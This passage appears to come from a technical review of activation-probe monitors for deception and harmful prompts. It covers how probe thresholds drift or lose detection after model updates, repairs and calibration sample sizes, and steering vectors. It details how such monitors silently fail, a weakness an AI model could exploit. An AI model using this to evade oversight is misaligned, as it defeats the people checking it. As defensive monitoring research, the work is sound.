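For the toy component, e is (0, 1) and r is (4, 0). When p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the direction is (3.2, 1), which gives role-play more than three times the weight of honesty. When p = q, the direction is (0, 1), which gives role-play no weight.

Equal shares require examples of every combination of instruction and reply, including honest replies to deceptive instructions and deceptive replies to honest ones. Getting a model to produce them all can take many attempts. If a model obeys an instruction to deceive 90% of the time, collecting 25 honest replies takes about 250 attempts, and if it obeys 99% of the time, about 2,500. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this by inserting honest answers after persona prompts. But the model would have been unlikely to write those answers itself, and a probe might learn to detect that.

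Training on responses from the model under test may matter as much as balancing the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other models' responses and applied it to those of Llama 3.1 8B. At the thresholds that caught the most lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses. In Qwen models, a detector trained on MASK and applied to DolusChat had false-positive rates above 30% when it caught 90% of the lies. Training data therefore need to cover both the contexts and the style of response that the monitor will encounter.

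After training, researchers should compute the AUROC on held-out contexts in two ways, by pooling all the contexts and by averaging the AUROCs from within each context. Considering both results together can help them decide what to do next.

| Pooled AUROC | Within-context AUROC | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe reads the response | Measure detection at a low false-positive rate |
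| High | About 0.5 | The probe reads the context | Retrain with context and label crossed |
| About 0.5 | High | Context shifts hide a real signal | Subtract a context-matched control |
| Any | Well below 0.5 | The probe reads something that runs against deception, such as disobedience | Add examples in which the two conflict |

A probe with a good average score can still do badly in one context. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe did worst on fictional personas in all three models, so a company with a role-play product should check the role-play score as well as the average.

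### When the intention lasts for the whole episode

Removing the context also carries a risk, because an intention to deceive can be just as constant as a prompt. Suppose that an agent's intention adds 4 points to the score on every turn on which it is present, and that an operator subtracts the average score for the episode to get rid of context shifts. If the intention is present for a fraction f of the turns, what remains on those turns is

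4 − 4f = 4(1 − f).

Centring within the episode works less well the more often an agent deceives. It preserves 3.5 of the 4 points when the agent deceives on 2 of 16 turns, and none when it deceives on every turn.

The baseline should therefore come from other episodes with the same system prompt and similar tasks, in which someone has verified that the agent behaved honestly. The pressure-free versions of the AgentDecept tasks could be a starting point, but honest runs under the same pressure would be better, because removing the pressure also changes the context. The operator can then watch for a rise in the probe's score within an episode and, separately, for an episode whose average score is high compared with these honest runs.

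Even this fails if the system prompt makes the agent deceptive in every episode, because no honest runs with that prompt exist. A small change to the scenario might then help, such as making Amy aware of the insider tip so that the agent has nobody to mislead. If the score stays high, the probe is probably reading the context. If it falls, it becomes more plausible that the probe responds to whether deception has a purpose, though the changed sentence could also have lowered the score by itself. Substituting a sentence of the same length that changes an irrelevant fact would show how large that effect is.

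## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid after a model update

A probe that can tell deceptive replies from honest ones still needs a threshold. Operators usually pick one that gives a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 1% of benign messages, and leave it in place. But whenever developers fine-tune the model, compress it or replace it with a new release, the false alarm rate can end up far from 1%, even if the probe ranks messages as well as before.

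### What a common shift does to the alarm rate

Suppose an update adds the same vector c to every activation, which fine-tuning can come close to doing. Since w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c, every score moves by w·c and the AUROC stays the same. But if w·c is positive, benign messages that scored just below the threshold T before the update can now reach it.

If benign scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a false-positive rate of 1% requires T = μ + 2.326σ. When an update raises the mean by d standard deviations and multiplies the spread by k, the rate becomes

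false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((2.326 − d)/k),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A rise of one standard deviation gives 1 − Φ(1.326), or about 9.2%. A 1.2-fold spread with no shift gives 1 − Φ(1.939), or about 2.6%. The two together give about 13%.

The next table adds harmful messages, which score three standard deviations higher on average and have the same spread.

| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
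|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Rise by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Fall by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Stretch 1.2-fold away from the benign mean | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |

The fall is probably the most dangerous of these changes. Operators will notice a ninefold increase in false alarms, but a monitor that misses most of the harmful messages looks much like one that is working when there are no harmful messages to detect.

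A looser threshold does not avoid the problem. With a 5% target, a rise of one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to 26%. This is a smaller relative increase than with a 1% target, but it adds many more false alarms.

### Sixteen updates with the old threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect on publicly released models. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced each model with its successor and kept the probe and threshold. Because the probes score prompts and not replies, the researchers could run the same texts through both models. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

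The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The table shows five of the 18 cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
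| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one later training stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs a little from the ratio of these two averages.) If 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, the monitor would raise about 1,050 alarms before the update, 40 of them correct, and about 15,200 after it, 79 of them correct. The last row is close to the example in which all scores fall by one standard deviation.

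The false alarm rate can rise even more for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At another layer of the first Mistral pair, the share of 250 such prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first group, which mostly compared a base model with its first instruction-tuned version and gave both models the raw prompt. In the second group of nine, which mostly compared later versions of instruction-tuned models using their chat templates, the rate doubled in two cases and more than halved in one. Shire and Kim warn that the kind of update and the prompt format changed together, so the difference between the groups can't be attributed to either. The result also depends on which tokens are read. When they read only the last position of the template and chose the layers again, none of the later updates doubled the rate, and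 two that had previously not lowered it at least halved it.

To test how much of the change in the false-positive rate came from a constant shift in the scores, the researchers rescaled the benign scores from before each update to have the mean and standard deviation measured after it, then recalculated the rate. Over 63 combinations of update and layer in the second group, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, these figures fell to 77.3% and 40.9%. A constant shift therefore explains only part of the change, and the spread of the scores also matters. Because the calculation uses scores from the updated model, it can explain the change in the false-positive rate but not predict it.

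A model update can raise a probe's false-positive rate far above its target even if it shifts the average benign activation almost at right angles to the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured this shift with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. The shift had a cosine similarity of only 0.041 with the probe's direction, but its length was about 51, so it moved the average activation 0.041 × 51 ≈ 2.1 units along that direction. The same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a shift of length 29, with only −0.04 units along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training. They ran each kind of training only once, so the difference may partly reflect chance.

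General measures of similarity between models can miss such a shift. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### When the ranking deteriorates too

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found much larger changes in AUROC. Duan froze probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals, then updated two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, either as a separate adapter or merged into the weights, or QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantised model. Combining the monitors, updates, layers and training seeds gave 2,520 cells.

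| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% of cells | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The personal-information probes were the most fragile, with a large fall in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for the refusal probes, which were the least fragile. Detection at a strict threshold could drop sharply even when AUROC changed only modestly. For the harmfulness probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

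A common shift cannot cause any of these falls. For normally distributed scores,

AUROC = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/√(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation for harmful messages and μ₋ and σ₋ are those for benign ones. Adding w·c to both means leaves the gap between them unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing either, since the gap and the spread grow together. For AUROC to fall, the gap has to shrink relative to the spread.

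This can happen when the difference between harmful and benign activations turns away from w. If the difference starts parallel to w and turns by an angle θ without changing length, the gap is multiplied by cos θ. In the example with a gap of three standard deviations, a turn of 30° lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.967, and a turn of 60° lowers it to 0.856. An update can also shrink the difference or add variation along w that is unrelated to harm.

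The angle alone is a poor predictor of how well an old probe will perform, because the spread along w can also change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) rotated the safety direction by 30° to 35° in four models, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

The information usually seems to survive the update. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. The old probe's weights no longer match where the model represents the information.

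It is not clear why the two studies differ so much. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. The studies used different models, datasets and amounts of training, and two other differences seem likely to matter. Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens, which should smooth out some of the disturbance, whereas Duan used only the last token of the prompt. Shire and Kim also took their main results from the layer where the original probe worked best, and at other layers AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.

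Deception monitors may be more exposed than either study suggests. In a small check with 12 cells, Duan found a change of −0.082 for probes on replies, compared with −0.030 for probes on prompts.

### Distinguishing a shift from a weaker signal

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to compare the two kinds of damage. In one case all the scores shifted, and in the other the activations shrank along the probe's direction while the noise in other directions stayed the same.

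| Change | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold | Slope of new scores on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% | 1.00 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% | 1.00 |
| Shrunk to 0.6 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 0.69 |
| Shrunk to 0.3 | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% | 0.45 |

A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% and 37% of the accuracy lost to the two kinds of shrinkage. (The comparison is with a probe retrained on the changed activations.)

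The last column suggests a simple diagnosis. Score the same messages with both models and fit a line,

new score = α + β × old score.

A β near 1 with little scatter points to a constant shift, and α gives its size. A β well below 1 means the signal has weakened or changed direction. The fit needs no labels, but the messages should include some harmful ones. If every benign score stays the same and every harmful score drops by two points, a line fitted to the benign scores alone will fit perfectly and miss the drop.

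The same distinction limits what we can conclude about quantisation from Duan's results. Varshney points out that some quantisation methods add a small offset to each coordinate, and a stable AUROC can't rule out a shift in the scores. Quantisation seems to barely change the ranking, but an operator still has to count the false alarms.

### Repairing the monitor

The simplest repair is to keep the probe and move the threshold. The operator runs stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. Restandardisation is an alternative for probes that first subtract a mean from each coordinate and divide by a standard deviation. The operator remeasures the means and standard deviations on the updated model and keeps the weights and threshold. Shire and Kim tried both repairs on their first nine cases.

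| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ 1% target |
|---|---|
| None | roughly 1.5 to 15 |
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Restandardisation on half benign, half harmful prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Restandardisation on traffic with 1% harmful prompts | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Moving the threshold corrects only the false-positive rate. On the first dataset, the updated Mistral model's probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts with the old threshold and 35.1% with the new one, slightly fewer than the 39.6% caught before the update. The apparent improvement in detection came entirely from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

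Restandardising on ordinary traffic was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cases. Restandardisation should cancel a constant shift exactly if the mix of prompts stays the same, since adding c to every activation also adds c to the mean that the probe subtracts. But the original mean came from a training set that was half harmful, and ordinary traffic is almost all benign. Its mean therefore lies much closer to the benign activations, and subtracting it raises every score. With a gap of three standard deviations between the classes, moving from 50% to 1% harmful prompts raises the scores by 0.49 × 3 = 1.47 standard deviations, which alone turns a 1% false-positive rate into about 20%.

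Another method avoids stored prompts by adjusting the threshold so that the monitor always flags the same share of traffic. It worked when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the flagged traffic. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection on the larger group of cases fell to 21–23%.

Realignment tries to undo the change in the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fits a map A from new activations to old ones, and applies the old probe to A·h. Duan tested this on 216 cells, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. It failed when the pairs of activations were shuffled or the map was random. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. AUROC doesn't depend on the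 alarm threshold, so a repaired monitor could still have had a badly wrong threshold.

Shire and Kim checked the threshold after realignment in 27 cases (their two groups of public updates and nine LoRA runs). With a map fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With an orthogonal map, which can only rotate or reflect the centred activations, this happened in 13. AUROC was acceptable throughout, both before and after realignment.

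Regression can produce this combination because its predictions vary less than the quantities they predict. If realigned scores keep their order and mean but only 80% of their original spread, AUROC is unchanged but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 1 − Φ(2.326/0.8), or about 0.2%. An orthogonal map does not shrink activations, but it can't correct a change of scale either. The evidence that shrinkage explains the observed errors is mixed. In an early test the orthogonal map gave more accurate alarm rates, as Shire and Kim had predicted, but their predictions for the spread of the scores were wrong. The advantage also mostly disappeared with a different probe setting. Setting a new threshold after realigning corrects the alarm rate whatever the cause.

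Retraining the probe handles changes in direction and scale, but it requires labels and a new threshold. Labels are a particular difficulty for a deception monitor because the updated model will write different replies from the old one, so stored replies are no longer examples of its behaviour. An operator can still run the stored replies through the updated model to measure the shift on fixed text, but it would be safer to set the threshold using new replies that someone has checked for honesty.

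Another approach is to build a probe that is less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, which they call anchors. If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles stay the same. Probes that use these angles kept their performance better than standard probes after LoRA, QLoRA and quantisation.

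A constant shift does change the angles, however, because they are measured from the origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but after adding (5, 5) to both, they are only about 10° apart. Subtracting the anchors' mean from every activation would prevent this, but the published method doesn't include that step. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between different models, detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. Like other probes, these need a threshold check after an update.

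### How many benign conversations are enough?

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates the smallest sample that can support a threshold. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among n independent benign conversations, so that only higher scores trigger an alarm.

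This threshold is too low only if it lies below the level that 5% of all benign conversations exceed. For that to happen, all n conversations in the sample must have scored below that level, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The operator therefore needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means at least 59 conversations. The same calculation gives the minimum for other limits.

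| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Independent benign conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum sample size, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so the monitor will probably miss more harmful messages than necessary. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, the operator can use the second-highest score with 100 conversations and the twelfth-highest with 372. For a 1% limit, the operator can use the fifth-highest with 1,000 conversations. Shire and Kim used roughly the tenth-highest of 1,000, which should give about 1% on average but without the same assurance that the rate stays within the limit.

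Tokens from the same conversation are not independent samples, and neither are repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose that 10% of conversations involve role-play, and that role-play pushes every token's score above the threshold. If an operator calibrates on 20 harmless conversations of 500 tokens each, the chance that none of them involves role-play is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The operator would then see no false alarms in 10,000 tokens, even though a tenth of all conversations would trigger the monitor. If each of the 10,000 tokens had come from a different conversation, the operator would have seen about 1,000 false alarms.

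The unit for counting false alarms should also match what an alarm interrupts. If an alarm on any turn stops the whole conversation, the operator should take the highest score from each benign conversation and set the threshold using those maxima. This keeps the false-alarm rate per conversation at its target, no matter how the false alarms are spread across turns.

Even a large enough sample protects the threshold only against chance error, and only if future conversations resemble the sample. Gao set a threshold to limit false alarms to 10%, using 100 benign cases from AgentDojo, a test of whether tool-using agents obey malicious instructions hidden in their data. On new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The probability of at least this many false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the old and new cases had come from the same distribution. Another benchmark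 had only 23 independent benign cases, so Gao set no threshold for it, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests whether thresholds for jailbreak detectors carry over to new data by setting the threshold on one benign dataset and counting false alarms on another. A deception monitor may need a separate threshold-setting sample for each system prompt that has its own offset, because a threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate on average can still give the wrong rate in every deployment.

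### Checks to run after each update

The direct check is to count how many stored benign conversations reach the old threshold in the updated model. With 1,000 conversations and a 1% false-positive rate, about ten should reach it, but chance alone will often make the count seven or thirteen. The formula at the start of this section gives a second estimate from the mean and spread of all 1,000 scores. Shire and Kim compared both methods with a rule based on Duan's AUROC limits across 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

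| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count above the old threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Large fall in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

Either of the first two checks is cheap enough to run every time. A full sequence could go as follows:

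1. Before the update, save a set of independent benign conversations and a smaller set of labelled harmful ones, with their scores and activations. Keep the prompt template as well, since a new template can shift the scores by itself.
2. Run the same texts through the updated model in the form that users will receive, including any quantisation. Count the benign conversations that reach the old threshold, and estimate the rate from their mean and spread.
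3. Fit the new scores to the old ones, and calculate the AUROC on the labelled set within each context. A slope near 1 and a stable AUROC suggest that a new threshold will be enough.
4. If the AUROC has fallen, try realignment first, because it needs no new labels. Retrain the probe if that doesn't restore the ranking.
5. Set a new threshold after any repair to the probe, using benign conversations that played no part in the repair. For a monitor that scores replies, use replies from the updated model.
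6. Measure both the false-positive and the true-positive rate on a further set of conversations, separately for each important deployment. If detection at the acceptable false-positive rate is now too low, moving the threshold again will not help.
7. Save the updated model's scores and activations for the next comparison, and replace some of the benign conversations with recent ones. Each new threshold carries its own 5% risk of exceeding the limit, so over 20 updates at least one is likely to do so unless the operator demands more than 95% confidence each time.

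## Steering with a constant vector and judging what it shows

Constant shifts in a monitor's scores can come from model updates or from fixed vectors deliberately added to the model's activations. Developers add these vectors to make the model more honest or less toxic, and researchers add them to find out what a direction in activation space means.

### Steering as a change of bias

Many steps in a transformer compute Wu + b, where u is the input, W a weight matrix and b a bias vector. Adding a steering vector v at strength α gives

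Wu + b + αv = Wu + (b + αv),

which is the same step with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to compare steering with LoRA. Steering changes the output by αv on every input, whereas LoRA changes it by αBAu, which depends on u.

A fine-tuned bias and a steering vector can still act at different places. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that bias-only fine-tuning usually changes a component's output before it joins the residual stream, while steering usually changes the stream afterwards. A new bias on the attention output therefore also affects the MLP in the same layer, unlike a vector added after the layer.

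A steering vector acts as a bias term, which many current models, including Llama, lack in the layers that write to the residual stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that a constant cannot be folded into the weight matrices, because its effect doesn't depend on the activations. Removing the direction of a unit vector d can be folded in, by replacing each matrix W that writes to the stream with W − ddᵀW. Amplifying d can also be folded in, but it only scales the component along d that an activation already has. If that component is zero, amplification does nothing, while a steering vector still adds its full amount.

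Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of answering "false" by 2 on every statement. The probability of that answer goes from 12% to 50% on one statement, from 50% to 88% on another and from 88% to 98% on a third. The model answers "false" more often, but the vector adds no information about which statements are false, and the statements keep the same ranking by probability of that answer. Adding a constant vector αv to an activation h preserves all the information h carries about the input, since anyone who knows αv can subtract it.

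Steering can still change how the model uses the information it has. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state and on the later computation. This is how a constant vector could produce triggered behaviour in the fine-tuning experiments. If a steered model answers more questions correctly, it may have started to use knowledge it already had, but that knowledge did not come from the vector.

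Xu and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the steering strength α. For each prompt, they took the ratio of the probability of a response that shows a trait to that of a matched response that doesn't. The log of this ratio rose roughly linearly at small strengths and then levelled off. They used the combined probability of the two responses to measure whether the model still does the task. It was highest near α = 0 and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. It would also fall if the model switched to other good wordings, so it is an imperfect measure.

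Averages can hide inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples gave similar activation differences, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The two results may be compatible, because Braun's measure accounts for the spread within each class, while the other study seems to have used the raw size of the difference.

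### Why the baseline matters

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to average the activations on examples of the desired behaviour. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why this works badly. They write each activation as

x_i = α_i f + b + n_i,

where f is the direction for the behaviour, b is a bias vector common to all of the model's activations and n_i is noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves b, which can be much larger than the part along f. Subtracting the average activation on general text removes b.

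In GPT-2 XL, the average activations on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all had the same top five tokens, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for the fantasy vector, and "humankind" and "interstellar" for the science-fiction vector.

Subtracting a contrast set also removes b, but it changes the vector in other ways too. The forum post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) gives the example of "love" minus "hate". The subtraction cancels the shared mean, but the resulting vector pushes the model both towards love and away from hate, which may be two separate directions.

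A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose activations have three coordinates: one for the common mean, one for being a story and one for genre. The average is (20, 0, 0) on general text, (20, 3, 2) on sports stories and (20, 3, −2) on fantasy stories. The table compares each sports vector, scaled to length 10, with the fantasy vector made the same way.

| Baseline subtracted | Sports vector before scaling | Genre part at length 10 | Cosine with the fantasy vector |
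|---|---|---|---|
| None | (20, 3, 2) | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Mean of general text | (0, 3, 2) | 5.5 | 0.38 |
| Mean of both kinds of story | (0, 0, 2) | 10 | −1 |

Without subtracting a baseline, 97% of the vector's squared length comes from the common mean, and the sports and fantasy vectors are almost the same. Raising α to add more of the genre would also add much more of the mean. Using general text as the baseline gives a vector for sports stories, while using stories as the baseline gives a vector for sports.

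Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring on GPT-J with six short tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer, centred vectors averaged 45.7% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for uncentred vectors. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and centring did not help at every layer. The size of the common mean did not seem to predict where centring would help, so the mean is probably not the only reason uncentred vectors are weak.

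### Adding to a direction, zeroing it or setting it to a baseline

The baseline matters again when an experimenter removes a direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is usually a poor stand-in for the absence of a behaviour, because typical activations are far from the origin. They measure each activation from a reference point h₀ instead:

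h = h₀ + P(h − h₀) + (h − h₀ − P(h − h₀)).

P projects a vector onto the direction r, so Ph = (r·h/‖r‖²)r. The middle term measures how far the activation is from the reference point along r, and the bracket contains everything perpendicular to r. A function with a constant reference point like this is called affine.

For the reference point they take μ₋, the mean activation on examples without the behaviour. With μ₊ as the mean on examples with it, they set r = μ₊ − μ₋. Their method, affine concept editing, then replaces an activation's component along r:

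h′ = h − Ph + Pμ₋ + αr.

At α = 0, every activation gets the component typical when the behaviour is absent, and at α = 1, every activation gets the component typical when it is present. For example, if μ₋ = (6, 1) and μ₊ = (10, 1), then r = (4, 0).

| Intervention | Formula | (7, 3) becomes | (9, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | h + r | (11, 3) | (13, 2) |
| Project to zero | h − Ph | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
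| Set to "absent" | h − Ph + Pμ₋ | (6, 3) | (6, 2) |
| Set to "present" | h − Ph + Pμ₋ + r | (10, 3) | (10, 2) |

Addition preserves the difference of 2 between the inputs, while the other three interventions erase it. Projecting to zero also moves the value past the "absent" mean and well outside the model's normal range, because zero is 6 below that mean and the two means are only 4 apart. Projecting to zero and setting to "absent" are, respectively, zero ablation and mean ablation of a single direction.

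Marshall and colleagues tried to control refusal in ten open-weight models. They intervened on all tokens at one layer near the middle of each model and used Llama 3 70B to classify whether the replies to harmful and harmless requests were refusals. With addition alone, the same α affected Llama 3 8B differently on harmful and harmless requests. With affine editing, the two refusal rates were much closer, and they nearly coincided at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. Affine editing brought the same improvement in the other models, although no method fully controlled some of them. In RWKV v5, a recurrent model, affine editing produced coherent text, while projecting to zero produced nonsense.

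These results are good evidence that a baseline makes control more precise. The comparison with addition is a little unfair, since addition is meant to preserve existing differences between prompts, and adding with α = 0 changes nothing. The team also chose each layer by inspecting the results, and tested only refusal. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports a related problem in eight models. Their last-layer activations share a large common mean, so projection from the origin also changes answers to ordinary requests.

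### Matching means and covariances

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, ask which affine change to the activations of one class, such as toxic text, makes them resemble those of another while altering them as little as possible. They build on an earlier theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the two classes have the same mean. The smallest change that achieves this, in average squared distance, is to add the difference between the means:

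h′ = h + μ₋ − μ₊ for toxic inputs, and h′ = h for the rest.

This is a theoretical justification for steering vectors, but only if the vector is added to one class. Adding it to every input moves both class means equally, so a linear classifier works as well as before. The method therefore needs a rule for choosing which inputs to change. Singh and colleagues added the same vector to each activation that was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, so whether the vector was applied depended on the input.

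Equal means can leave the classes with different spreads, which a non-linear classifier could detect. A second method also matches the covariances:

h′ = μ₋ + A(h − μ₊), with A = Σ₊^(−½)(Σ₊^(½) Σ₋ Σ₊^(½))^(½) Σ₊^(−½),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. In one dimension, A is just the ratio of the standard deviations. If toxic activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and non-toxic ones a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, a toxic activation of 3 moves to 6 under mean matching and to 8 when the spreads match as well.

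Singh and colleagues tested both methods on toxic text and on gender bias. For gender bias, they moved the activations for men's biographies towards those for women's and trained a classifier to predict occupations. The gender gap is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts an occupation.

| Measure | No steering | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
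|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, GPT-2 large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 large | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Changing how the activations vary worked better than shifting their mean in every case, but it made the text somewhat less fluent. In Llama 2, the constant shift barely reduced the gender gap. One possible reason is that the mean activations for men and women can be the same overall but differ within an occupation. Several methods that need extra training, or gradients during generation, reduced toxicity further.

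### Does the model use the direction that steers it?

When adding a vector changes a behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that the model itself uses that direction for the behaviour, and that a monitor should read it. A rough calculation shows why neither follows. Let y be a later quantity, such as the score for refusing, and let g be the gradient of y with respect to the activation h. For a direction v of length one and small changes:

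- Adding αv changes y by α(g·v).
- Reading v gives v·h, which is useful if it differs between the classes.
- Projecting v out changes y by −(v·h)(g·v).

Steering depends on how later layers respond to v, and detection depends on whether the activations vary along v. The effect of projection, or "silencing", depends on both.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly (AUROC 1), but adding that difference to the model's activations made it invent more answers. The direction they used to produce refusals had an AUROC of only about 0.7, so it would have made a much worse monitor.

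Their claim that detecting and steering use nearly perpendicular directions is less well supported. A second detection direction, which they built from the output weights of cautious words such as "Unfortunately", did steer the model. In a test with 20 invented entities, it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%. The test had too few questions to show that one steers better than the other.

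Adding a vector that detects a concept well can also suppress that concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found 45 such vectors among mean differences computed for single attention heads, across three models and five concepts, including truthfulness and corrigibility. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model became steadily less wealth-seeking as α increased. The team searched for such vectors, so the count doesn't show how common they are. But when they used later heads' responses to decide which vectors to reverse, a standard steering method improved in 27 of 30 experiments, which suggests that the problem matters in practice.

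In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and silencing for refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users). The researcher reported that every direction could steer the model, with the rate of the behaviour falling as more of the direction was subtracted. Projecting the direction out often, but not always, lowered the rate too.

| Model and behaviour | Mean difference projected out | Logistic-regression direction projected out |
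|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Silenced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silenced | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Not silenced | Not silenced at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

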